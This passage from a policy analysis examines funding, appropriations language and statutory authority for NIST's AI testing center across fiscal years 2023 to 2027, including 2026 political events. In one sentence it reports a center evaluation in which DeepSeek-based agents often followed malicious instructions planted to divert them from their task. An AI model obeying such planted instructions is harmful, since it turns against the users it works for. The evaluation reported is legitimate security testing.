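Some of the other powers in the bills would change little. H.R. 9363 would let the center sign voluntary testing agreements with developers and share information with similar institutes abroad, and NIST has been doing both. The original version of S. 4178 went further and would have let the institute's director accept gifts and enter into many kinds of contracts. The committee dropped those provisions and instead proposed a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology (metrology is the science of measurement). The foundation could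 have raised private money for NIST's work and paid for fellowships, travel and housing for visiting researchers. This would have been a rare case of a codification bill bringing in money without an appropriation. S. 3952 does not include the foundation.

The duties themselves do need money. They include evaluations, measurement research and classified tests, and the classified tests also require cleared staff and secure rooms. If Congress codified these duties but left the budget at $10 million, the same staff would have to meet more obligations, some with deadlines, such as publishing the center's definition of a covered frontier system within 180 days. Staff might then have to write a required report instead of running a test.

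### Whether the House requires a statute first

One procedural argument for codification is that Congress should not, or even cannot, fund an office it has not authorized. The argument rests on clause 2 of House Rule XXI, which bars general appropriations bills from funding "an expenditure not previously authorized by law," except for certain projects already under way. The rule helps the committees that write authorizing laws keep control of policy by stopping appropriators from creating programs through spending bills.

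The House enforces the rule only if a member raises a point of order, a formal objection, when it considers the bill. If the presiding officer agrees, the provision comes out. The House usually prevents this by voting beforehand to waive such objections. The rule does not apply to continuing resolutions, because they do not count as general appropriations bills. Congress spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on programs whose authorizations have expired.

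The center would be hard to challenge under Rule XXI in any case. A member can object only to the text of a bill, and the text does not mention the center. The member would have to challenge the STRS paragraph, which funds NIST's laboratories, and the NIST Act plainly permits that funding.

The rule concerns the expenditure, not the name of the office, and NIST already has authority over AI testing and standards under section 22A of the NIST Act. That would answer a member who objected to a separate line for the center because no law establishes it. The codification bills, H.R. 9497 and H.R. 9363, both reflect this overlap by directing the center to avoid unnecessarily duplicating NIST's work under that section. A better objection would be that the 2020 law that added section 22A authorized specific sums for NIST's AI work only through fiscal 2025. But NIST's duties under the section remain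 in force, and Congress set aside at least $55 million for that work in fiscal 2026, after the authorized sums had run out.

The clearest test of the rule is the first appropriation, in 2024, when it did not stop Congress from funding an institute that no statute had established. The Senate has a comparable but weaker rule. Senator Cantwell was one of the senators who had asked for the money, although she chaired the Commerce Committee, which has authority over NIST, and might have been expected to insist on an authorization first.

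Codification could even create a problem under Rule XXI where none exists now. When a law authorizes a specific sum, the House treats it as a ceiling, and a member can object to an appropriation that exceeds it. If H.R. 9363 became law with its present figure, a $28 million line for the center in the text of an appropriations bill could draw such an objection, and a $100 million line certainly could. The House could waive the rule, or appropriators could keep the amount in report language as they do today. Obernolte could avoid the problem by authorizing "such sums as may be necessary," a common phrase that sets no ceiling, but his bill would then give appropriators no figure to work toward.

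## The view that neither money nor a statute is the main limit

Some people who follow the center closely doubt that more funding or a statute codifying it would help much, because AI companies and senior officials could still ignore its findings. A few Trump administration officials have suggested instead that NIST should stick to standards, or that too much testing would slow the industry down. If they are right, the center may not need to grow.

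### An office with no power to compel

Transformer makes the fullest case that the center lacks authority. It accepts that the center is short of money and praises its staff, who include Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. But neither the companies nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to act on the staff's findings. A bigger staff would produce more findings, with no guarantee that anyone would use them. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) puts more of the blame on the administration, arguing that it has undermined trust in its oversight of AI by gutting agencies and being open to outside interests.

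The center's capacity depends partly on companies, because they decide whether it gets a model to test. Officials decide whether to use the results, so the center could have plenty of capacity and still have very little influence.

The law does not require companies to cooperate. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, left testing voluntary. Participating developers would give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

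Five leading developers have signed agreements with the center, so outright refusal has not been the main problem so far. But any of them could legally withhold a particular model or hand it over too late for serious testing.

The Commerce Department has ways to coerce developers that the center lacks. In June, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take its Mythos and Fable models offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the result as effectively a licensing regime. Companies may now be more willing to cooperate with voluntary testing because they know what else the department can do. They may also share less, for fear of losing a product after a bad result.

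### The center's position in 2026

People who think the center lacks political backing usually cite four events from 2026. The first is the removal of its head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April. Transformer says the White House forced him out four days into the job. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed him after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

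The Commerce Department gave a milder account. An official told Mitchell (2026) that the department had decided to move in a different direction, and *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* reports that Burns was still onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall instead. The accounts disagree about who made the decision and whether Burns had properly started, but not about how quickly he lost the post.

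In May the department deleted the web page for NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters checked the site and confirmed the deletion in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first led to an error message and later to the center's website. The deletion is the best documented of the four events but probably the least important, because removing the announcement does not cancel the agreements.

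The halt to publishing did more damage. In June, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the center to stop releasing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. Hindustan Times carried the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeated the Journal's account without independently confirming it.

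The evidence that publication stopped is better. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. By then the original reason had weakened, since a White House official had told Semafor that the testing framework the order required was finished on schedule by 1 August.

The center's part in decisions about frontier models is harder to check because the important conversations were private. The Anthropic dispute began when Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic's models with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, with little effect on the decision. Axios similarly lists Lutnick, Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles among the people running AI policy, and mentions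 Fall only as holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated abroad.

Axios treats Lutnick as a leading figure, while Transformer gives him a lesser role. If Axios is right, the center's own department took the lead yet seems to have made little use of the center. That matters because the dispute was partly about a technical question, whether other models had the same abilities, and the center's job is to make such comparisons. Anthropic argued that other models could do what had alarmed Amazon's researchers. A Journal reporter told PBS that many cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's findings agreed that other models had similar abilities and thought the government had overreacted.

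The executive order also gave the main technical work to other agencies. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. They also decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models." The order mentions the commerce secretary only as someone to consult. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

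The center's position became even less clear over the following months. Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. By mid-October the administration had renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. None of the four leaders named in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* came from the Commerce Department.

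The administration also planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to The Information, as relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with Commerce. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials now had instructions to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure there could change or suppress findings, while others think the move could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

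### Whether a statute or more money would have helped

Obernolte's codification bill, H.R. 9363, would have prevented very little of this. It would require the commerce secretary to appoint a qualified director, but Fall was qualified, having run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official who can appoint a director can usually also dismiss one, unless a law limits that power. The bill would also give the director a seat in White House policy discussions, which might have helped more, but in June the center already had test results and needed senior officials to take them seriously.

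A statute could have done more about the publishing halt only if it had required the center to publish, since the center can meet a duty to evaluate models by testing them in private. A clear duty to publish, with an exception for dangerous details, would have made a blanket halt unlawful.

Even then, the administration might not have complied. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes how the office that independently reviews American weapons moved its annual reports behind a login that only holders of a Defense Department access card can use, even though the law requires it to put them online. A defense official said adversaries could use AI to find military weaknesses in the reports. The department had earlier cut the office's staff by about 74 percent and its budget by nearly 80 percent.

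The legal duty did not keep the reports public, but it gave Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross a specific violation to challenge. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, had a much weaker basis for objecting in June that the center had stopped publishing research. His letter, published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), could only ask the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible."

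More money would not have directly prevented any of the four events. The White House can dismiss a director or stop a report whatever the center's budget is. The Burns case also suggests a limit to what higher salaries can achieve. Many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. If the White House rejects candidates because of a former employer, the center may lose these people even when it can afford to pay them.

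Some proposals would go beyond codification and put duties on companies. One section of the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would move the center from NIST to elsewhere in Commerce and have it license private organizations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow its recommendations. According to the Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues, Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build new models.

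Such duties would give auditors or the government more information than voluntary agreements can guarantee, but a president could still rely on other advisers. Congress can require an agency to consult the center before acting, but the officials in charge may still distrust the center's advice.

### Whether technical competence brings influence

Supporters of more funding can reasonably reply that technical competence is itself a source of influence, and that it costs money. In May 2025 the leaders of the House committee on competition with China, one from each party, urged Lutnick to have the institute study Chinese AI. They cited its "unique technical expertise," according to LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Urge AI Safety Institute to Counter China's Growing AI Threat*. The following month, Lutnick included assessing foreign systems among the center's duties, although the letter may not have been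 the reason.

The center's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is stronger evidence. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of which the center built with universities and other agencies. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a task. Lutnick called the evaluation "groundbreaking," and Budd later cited the center's DeepSeek research when he argued for letting the center publish again.

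Still, that result was easy for the administration to welcome, and Lutnick presented it as proof that "American AI dominates." The episode shows that good technical work can win political support when it helps the administration's case, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if the center found a serious danger in a popular American model.

The center's competence has also won it support in the industry. OpenAI asked the government to strengthen the center, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised the center's ability to do sophisticated testing. That support did not end the publishing halt. The plan to move three of the center's officials to the White House may be a sign that their expertise was in demand, but it would give those three more influence while leaving a small office to replace them.

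Money could have made the most difference before the Anthropic dispute began. Amazon reported the danger, so senior officials started from a company's account of it. A larger center might have found the same weakness first and been able to tell them whether other models shared it. Officials could still have ignored the center's advice, but they would have found it harder to leave it out of the decision.

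### The case for a smaller or standards-only center

Kratsios, who urged the center in January to concentrate on standards, argued that good standards would help AI spread across many industries, MeriTalk reported. There is also a practical case for this focus, because the NSA has far more experience with classified cyber threats and leading AI companies agreed to work with independent auditors under the White House accord in September. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press article what role would be left for government testing. One answer is that NIST could write the standards and let other organizations run most of the tests.

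Other officials are sometimes associated with this view but hold a different one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned that overzealous testing by any government office could slow the release of new models. When Lutnick renamed the institute in 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." But in the same statement he told the center to evaluate commercial AI systems, so he was objecting to regulation more than to testing.

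By July, Kratsios himself had shifted his emphasis toward testing. The two jobs are hard to separate, because NIST can't write good standards for testing AI without doing a fair amount of testing. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for checking whether they act safely in the real world. Older methods might confirm that an agent had booked the right flight but miss a serious mistake it made along the way. To write a better method, NIST would need staff who had studied many such failures in current systems, along with the computing and model access to reproduce them. A center that only wrote standards could save money by skipping the rush to test each new model before release, but it would still need some of the same expensive specialists.

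## What Congress provided, fiscal years 2023 to 2027

Congress has set aside up to $10 million a year for the center since fiscal 2024, or at most $30 million over three years. It did not increase NIST's laboratory funding in any of those years to cover the cost. The administration wants to more than double the center's budget in fiscal 2027. House appropriators have offered a little over half of what the administration requested, and for now agencies are funded at last year's levels.

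The amounts below are in millions of dollars. Most come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the agency's detailed case for the President's request, and the two presentations by Gates and Szakal. A dash means there is no confirmed figure.

| Fiscal year | Item | Request | House | Senate | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Laboratory funding | – | – | – | About 890 |
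| | NIST's AI work | – | – | – | – |
| | The institute | Did not exist | Did not exist | Did not exist | Did not exist |
| 2024 | Laboratory funding | – | – | – | 857.2 |
| | NIST's AI work | – | – | – | – |
| | The institute | None | None | None | Up to 10 |
| 2025 | Laboratory funding | – | – | – | 857.2 |
| | NIST's AI work | Increase of 47.7 | – | – | 51.0 |
| | The center | Part of the AI increase | – | – | Up to 10, carried forward |
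| 2026 | Laboratory funding | 707.2 | – | – | 843.9 |
| | NIST's AI work | – | – | – | At least 55 (NIST lists 56.0) |
| | The center | – | – | – | Up to 10 (NIST lists 11.0) |
| 2027 | Laboratory funding | 729.2 | 725.4 | – | Pending |
| | NIST's AI work | 73.0 | – | – | Pending |
| | The center | About 27 | Up to 15 | – | Pending |

### Fiscal 2023 and 2024

The fiscal 2023 spending act became law in late December 2022, ten months before the Commerce Department announced the institute. NIST already had AI researchers and paid them out of its laboratory funding, about $890 million that fiscal year. In January 2023 the agency published its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST's latest submission gives AI figures only from fiscal 2025 onward, so it is uncertain how much of the $890 million went to AI.

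The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 did, however, authorize $77.4 million for NIST's AI activities in fiscal 2023, rising to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025. NIST reported that it had $51.0 million for AI in fiscal 2025, a little over half the authorized amount, including money for the institute.

This is probably the best available evidence of how an authorized sum would affect the center's budget, since it involves the same agency, kind of work and appropriations committees. The appropriators clearly did not feel bound by the number. They might have provided even less without it, but the precedent is evidence against expecting a figure in a codification bill to raise the center's budget to that level.

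The institute's first money, up to $10 million, came in March 2024 with the fiscal 2024 act. The President had submitted his request for that year in March 2023, before the institute existed, and the House and Senate committees drafted their bills that summer. The figure therefore came from the four senators' January letter rather than the usual process, in which an agency proposes a sum and two committees revise it. The negotiators made it the maximum in the final explanatory statement.

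Laboratory funding fell by about $33 million that year, to $857.2 million. The STRS account as a whole appeared to grow because it carried $222.8 million in earmarks, according to Gates and Szakal. NIST could not spend the earmarks on the institute, so it had to pay for the new office out of a smaller research budget.

### Fiscal 2025 and the full-year continuing resolution

For the following year, the Biden administration proposed increasing NIST's AI funding by $47.7 million, part of which would have gone to the institute. The increase, which the advocacy coalition endorsed, would have nearly doubled the $51.0 million that NIST later reported for AI in fiscal 2025.

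Congress never passed a regular fiscal 2025 appropriations bill that could have granted the request. Instead, it passed a full-year continuing resolution in March 2025, almost halfway through the fiscal year, that kept most CJS accounts at their fiscal 2024 level.

The STRS account nevertheless fell from $1,080.0 million to $857.2 million. The $222.8 million drop equals the amount that outside projects had received the year before, and laboratory funding did not change. The Congressional Research Service (2026) attributes the reductions in CJS accounts to the removal of earmarks.

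The institute therefore stayed at up to $10 million for another year. The request for more had no bill to go into, so it was not voted down or rejected on its merits. Congressional leaders can write exceptions into a continuing resolution for programs that urgently need more money, but they usually reserve these for much larger accounts, so a small office is especially likely to miss out on an increase.

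NIST also obligated only $38.2 million of the $51.0 million appropriated for AI that year, about three-quarters. Across the STRS account, obligations came within 2 percent of the appropriation. Vacancies don't seem to explain the difference, because the AI program had the equivalent of 67 full-time employees for 81 authorized positions, or 83 percent, the same share as in the rest of the account. More likely, NIST was slow to sign contracts and buy equipment, perhaps because it did not know its budget until March and the office then changed its name and priorities in June.

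These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so they do not show how much the center itself left unspent. NIST had $12.8 million more for AI than it managed to commit, which exceeds the center's entire yearly allotment and complicates the argument that only appropriations are missing. STRS funds do not expire, so the money remained available. NIST planned to obligate $70.0 million for AI in fiscal 2026, $14.0 million more than Congress appropriated that year. Leftover money can pay for a temporary increase in testing or computing, but not for permanent staff, because it runs out.

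### Fiscal 2026

The Trump administration's first full budget request would have reduced laboratory funding to $707.2 million. Appropriators in both chambers proposed more. A House subcommittee approved $1.28 billion for NIST overall, according to MeriTalk. The Senate committee voted 19 to 10 for a bill with $1.6 billion for NIST, including about $1 billion for STRS (Friedman, 2025, *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill*).

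The final act provided $1,847.1 million, more than either committee had proposed. That is unusual for a compromise and was again due to earmarks, which came to $663.2 million across NIST's accounts. Laboratory funding fell slightly but stayed well above the request. The committees' totals for NIST were therefore a poor guide to what its researchers would get, and the totals in the fiscal 2027 bills may be too.

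Of the $55 million that Congress set aside for NIST's AI work, at most $10 million was for the center. People often credit the center with the full amount, which makes it look more than five times as large as it is and would make the administration's proposed increase for fiscal 2027 look like a steep cut.

Adding the two amounts together is also wrong. NIST did not have $65 million for AI that year.

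The other discrepancy, between the $10 million that the press reports and the $11.0 million that NIST lists for the center, is harder to explain. There is also a $1 million gap in the figures for NIST's AI work as a whole, since Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million and NIST lists $56.0 million. The simplest explanation is that NIST moved an extra $1 million of laboratory funding into AI and gave it to the center. That would appear to exceed the $10 million maximum, but the statement provided the money "to expand" NIST's AI efforts through the center, and NIST may have read the maximum as a limit on the expansion only.

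Inflation is a less likely explanation than the first, because it could account for the center's $11 million but not the AI line's $56.0 million. NIST calls the $11 million the center's "existing base." In federal budgeting, an office's base for the coming year is its current funding plus expected increases in costs such as pay and health insurance. NIST added $947,000 to the AI line for rising costs in fiscal 2027, and $10 million plus $947,000 rounds to $11 million. However, the $56.0 million is the amount before that adjustment.

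Congress specified $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, while NIST's managers report $11.0 million. The two figures measure different things, so the larger one does not mean that Congress voted for an increase.

### Whether the $10 million was new money

Appropriators told NIST to pay for the new testing office out of its existing funds, and they never raised laboratory funding to cover the cost. Laboratory funding fell by about $33 million in fiscal 2024, when Congress first specified the $10 million for the office. It stayed flat in fiscal 2025 and fell by another $13.3 million in fiscal 2026.

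In fiscal 2026, funding for AI rose by $5.0 million from the year before, and funding for quantum research and biotechnology rose by much more. Over the same period, NIST's budget for core measurement science and services fell by $56.8 million, from $388.8 million to $332.0 million. Some of that drop may reflect NIST relabeling projects rather than stopping them. Even so, while its laboratory funding is shrinking, NIST can expand favored programs, including the center, only by taking money from others.

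Congress might have cut the laboratories even more without the center to attract support. Schumer and the four senators who asked for the first $10 million were influential, and their interest may have helped NIST as a whole. The totals don't rule this out, but NIST still had to pay for the center out of a budget $33 million smaller than the previous one.

So far Congress has given the center a share of a fixed or falling sum, although advocates of larger appropriations usually talk as if Congress could simply give it more. The rest of NIST can absorb a share of $10 million. A share of $27 million, or of the $100 million that Obernolte has mentioned, would noticeably reduce funding for other laboratories, including some that supply the chemists, biologists and computer scientists whose help the center needs. Neither side in the dispute over money and statutes has said much about this problem.

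### The Technology Modernization Fund

It is unclear how much of the center's $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund has reached NIST. The General Services Administration, which runs the fund, usually releases money in stages as projects meet their goals.

NIST's submission lists a single transfer from the General Services Administration, of $4.3 million, paid into the STRS account in fiscal 2025 for "IT modernization." The source and purpose fit a first payment from the loan, although NIST names neither the fund nor the center. The submission lists no similar transfer for fiscal 2026 or 2027.

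NIST's budget tables show at most $4.3 million of the $10 million, though more may have arrived since NIST prepared them in the spring. If it has not, the center had less to spend in fiscal 2026 than the roughly $15 million that Transformer seems to assume when comparing it with the British institute. A loan of $4.3 million would equal more than two-fifths of the center's yearly allotment, but it is a one-time sum and cannot support a larger permanent staff.

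### The fiscal 2027 request

The administration has asked for $73.0 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2027, up from $56.0 million. The increase for the center is the only program increase in NIST's request. The administration also proposes reducing laboratory funding to $729.2 million.

NIST has published two totals for the center. The submission gives $27 million, made up of a base of $11 million and an increase of $16 million. Gates and Szakal's June slides show the center growing from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The difference is the same $947,000 adjustment for rising costs. The slides count the whole $17.0 million by which the AI line would grow, whereas the submission counts only the $16.053 million for new work. The adjustment covers AI staff throughout NIST, not just in the center, so $27 million is the better figure.

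### The House bill

The House Appropriations Committee has responded with a smaller increase. It approved its fiscal 2027 CJS bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, according to the American Educational Research Association's notice *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). Two days later, the committee filed the bill as H.R. 8845, together with House Report 119-652, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026).

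The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) does not name the center. Its NIST section provides $1 billion for STRS and reserves $274.6 million of that for earmarks. The remaining $725.4 million for laboratories is slightly less than even the administration requested.

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) provides "up to $15,000,000" for the center in the accompanying draft report, which it prepared for the markup. That is $5 million more than the previous maximum, but about $12 million less than the request. It would be $4 million more than the $11.0 million that NIST says the center has now.

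The center's testers would gain even less than that, because the committee wants NIST to use part of the $15 million for grants on AI chip security and on ways to verify a chip's location, which could help the government enforce export controls. The committee does not say how large the grants should be. If NIST spent $4 million on them, the center would have no more money for evaluating models than it has today.

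A Republican president asked for $27 million, but a Republican House committee offered $15 million and cut the laboratories by slightly more than he had proposed. Six weeks later, another House committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363 and its $20 million. House appropriators show no sign of opposing the center, since they raised its maximum by 50 percent in a year when they cut most of NIST. But they had a limited total to divide, and they gave other items higher priority than the White House did, including earmarks and the $175 million program for small manufacturers that the administration wanted to end.

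### The Senate draft

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own version on 12 November, with an explanatory statement and a summary. Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas, who leads the CJS subcommittee, is the named sponsor. The text has no bill number and still has a June 2026 heading, which suggests the committee had hoped to act on it in the summer.

Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts the proposed total for NIST at $1.1 billion. The summary does not divide this among laboratories, construction and manufacturing, or give an amount for AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses general support for AI research at NIST and elsewhere, without specifying an amount.

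If the Senate matched the House on manufacturing and construction, which together come to about $300 million, its total would leave roughly $800 million for STRS. The laboratories would then do better than under the House bill only if the Senate kept earmarks in that account below about $75 million. They could match fiscal 2026 only if the Senate spent less than the House on manufacturing and construction. A large increase for the center would again have to come mostly from other NIST programs.

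Publishing a draft is a weaker step than approving a bill. In November 2020, the Senate Appropriations Committee similarly released all its spending bills without first debating them, as a starting point for talks with the House. The committee released the last five of this year's bills on 16 November, so negotiators now have a Senate position on every part of the budget. They will have to set the center's funding in the final explanatory statement, and they can choose a figure that was in neither committee's bill, as negotiators did for fiscal 2024.

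### What the stopgap does to the increase

Until Congress finishes the fiscal year 2027 appropriations, the center does not have its increase, because the continuing resolution that runs to 11 December 2026 generally holds agencies to the fiscal year 2026 rate.

The period from 1 October to 11 December is 72 days, about a fifth of the year. The center's share for those days would be about $2.0 million at $10 million a year, about $3.0 million at the House figure, and about $5.3 million at the administration's figure. These amounts are illustrative, because a continuing resolution sets a rate for the STRS account, not for the center. NIST could in principle move some laboratory money to the center early.

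NIST has good reasons to keep spending low and delay job offers under the stopgap. Hiring dozens of people for an expanded testing program might well count as a new activity, which the stopgap probably bars. NIST also does not know whether its laboratories will soon lose money. If the House figure prevailed, laboratory funding would fall by 14 percent, and NIST would have to make the whole cut in the remaining months of the fiscal year.

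If Congress eventually passes a regular bill with more for the center, the increase will cover the full fiscal year, and NIST can carry over whatever it does not use. The center would not lose money because of the delay, but it would lose time, which matters for an office that tests new models as companies release them. NIST's fiscal 2026 spending plan was still under review nearly five months after the act became law. On a similar schedule, the staff NIST wants to hire with fiscal 2027 money might not start until the summer of 2027 or later.

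A second full-year continuing resolution would be worse for the center, which would probably spend a fourth year at about $10 million. The administration's request and the House's $15 million would lapse, as the Biden administration's $47.7 million request did. Such a resolution remains possible as of mid-November 2026. H.R. 8845 and H.R. 9363 will expire if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027.

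## How far report language and riders direct the money

Negotiators will probably put the center's figure in the explanatory statement for the final fiscal 2027 CJS bill, as they did for fiscal 2024 and 2026. NIST would know how much Congress expects it to spend on the center, but it would have no legal duty to spend that amount. Only the text of an act can create that duty, and NIST's section of the fiscal 2026 act does not mention the center.

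### Where Congress can put an instruction

Committee reports have the least legal force. Two dealt with the center's fiscal 2026 money: the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), from July, and the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), from September. Such reports go through a bill account by account. They can also define an agency's programs and set rules for moving money between them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Report Language* (2021). But a report gives the views of only one chamber's committee, and neither chamber votes on it.

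An explanatory statement is not part of the law, but it carries more weight than the House and Senate committee reports because negotiators from both chambers have agreed on it. It also settles conflicts between the two reports.

Section 4 of the fiscal 2026 act does not make the center's figure law. As printed in the Congressional Record, the section gives the statement "the same effect" as one from a conference committee, the formal body that reconciles House and Senate bills, and a conference committee's statement does not bind agencies. There was no such committee for this act, so without section 4 the statement's standing would have been unclear.

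Congress can make part of a statement binding by referring to it in the act. The text in the Congressional Record does this for about $4.9 billion of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's money, which "shall be for the purposes and in the amounts specified in the tables" in the statement. It also makes the amounts in a table legal minimums for science education at the National Science Foundation, and it makes the list of $405.3 million in earmarks from NIST's laboratory account binding. Each outside project on that list therefore has an amount fixed by law, but the center, which is part of NIST, does not.

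Congress can direct money most plainly by putting the instruction in the act itself, usually in a clause that begins "Provided, That." One such clause lets NIST spend no more than $5,000 of its laboratory account on official receptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* explains that exceeding such a cap violates the Antideficiency Act, the main law against overspending by federal agencies. Giving the center no money, by contrast, would not break the law.

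### Why agencies can ignore report language and usually follow it

The Supreme Court case *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) concerned a program in much the same position as the center. The Indian Health Service provided clinical care to disabled Native American children in the Southwest. Congress knew about the program and kept funding the Service, but no statute created the program or set money aside for it. In 1985 the Service ended the care and reassigned the staff to a planned national program, and families of the children sued.

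The Court ruled unanimously that judges could not review the decision. When Congress appropriates a lump sum, the agency may divide it among any purposes the law allows, and expectations in committee reports are not legally binding. The Court added that ignoring those expectations may expose an agency to "grave political consequences."

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had taken the same position in its 1975 *LTV Aerospace* decision. Congressional negotiators had told the Navy in a report to adapt whichever new fighter the Air Force selected. The Navy picked a different design, which became the F-18, and a losing bidder complained. GAO found no violation because the instruction was not in the act. It reasoned that Congress knows how to write a binding restriction, so when Congress appropriates a lump sum without one, it presumably does not intend one.

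Even members of Congress sometimes assume report language is law. In a dispute over a $2.4 billion lump sum for the Labor Department, GAO was asked to confirm that the department "must" divide the money as a Senate report instructed.

Antonin Scalia, then an appeals court judge, wrote in 1984 that a lump sum leaves its distribution to the agency "as a matter of law, at least" (quoted in a legal opinion on the Medical and Public Health Law Site). His qualification matters because agencies need money from the appropriations committees every year. The House Appropriations Committee wrote in its fiscal 2026 report that the system depends on "comity," or mutual respect. If an agency does not show it, the committee may write each program's amount into law, and the agency would then need a new act of Congress to change any amount.

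Appropriators have already punished the Commerce Department mildly. The full-year continuing resolution for fiscal 2025 required agencies to submit spending plans. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, Commerce, NASA and the National Science Foundation sent nothing substantive, so the committee reduced their freedom to transfer money between accounts. But the threat of such punishment can be weak. Commerce did not meet the requirement even though it was law, and six months after the committee's complaint, Congress again gave NIST's laboratories a lump sum.

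### "Up to" and "no less than"

An instruction's wording matters as much as its location. The fiscal 2026 statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ provides "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI work but "up to $10,000,000" for the center, so NIST could comply without spending anything on the center.

Suppose NIST gave the center $4 million. The result would depend on both the wording and where Congress had put it.

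| Wording | In the explanatory statement | In the text of the act |
|---|---|---|
| "Up to $10,000,000" | NIST follows the instruction | NIST obeys the law |
| "No less than $10,000,000" | NIST ignores the instruction but breaks no law | NIST breaks the law if it spends the other $6 million on something else |

The center's actual position, in the top left of the table, has the least protection. The $55 million floor would not help much, because NIST could move the other $6 million to its Information Technology Laboratory and still spend the full $55 million on AI. The center would then lose more than half its budget even though NIST had followed both instructions.

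If NIST spent the money on other permitted work, that would not normally count as impoundment. Impoundment, which the Impoundment Control Act limits, means withholding money that Congress has appropriated.

A spending ceiling in report language is also weak. Even if the $11.0 million that NIST lists for the center breaches the instruction, it does not violate the Antideficiency Act, because the appropriations act sets no cap on the center.

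The Senate committee's earlier report "provides $6,000,000" for the center, without the words "up to," which most naturally means that NIST should spend the full $6 million. The House report offered "up to $10,000,000," and the negotiators adopted both the House's figure and its "up to" wording. As a result, the final language allows NIST to spend more than the Senate committee proposed but doesn't call for a definite amount.

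The institute's $10 million for fiscal 2024 was also a ceiling, set in a nonbinding statement. The full-year continuing resolution for fiscal 2025 probably extended the ceiling in practice, but not in law, because a continuing resolution carries forward only the legal terms of earlier acts. During the change of administration, the institute's budget therefore depended on a statement written for the previous year's money.

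Even the center's allies blur the difference between a maximum and a minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) told House appropriators in April that Congress had appropriated money for NIST "with $10 million allocated" to the center, although $10 million is a maximum. Gastfriend writes that the same bill provides "up to $55 million" for NIST's AI work, although $55 million is a minimum. Advocates who want to protect the center would do better to ask appropriators for "no less than $10 million", because the current wording doesn't guarantee that amount.

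### What Congress told the center to test

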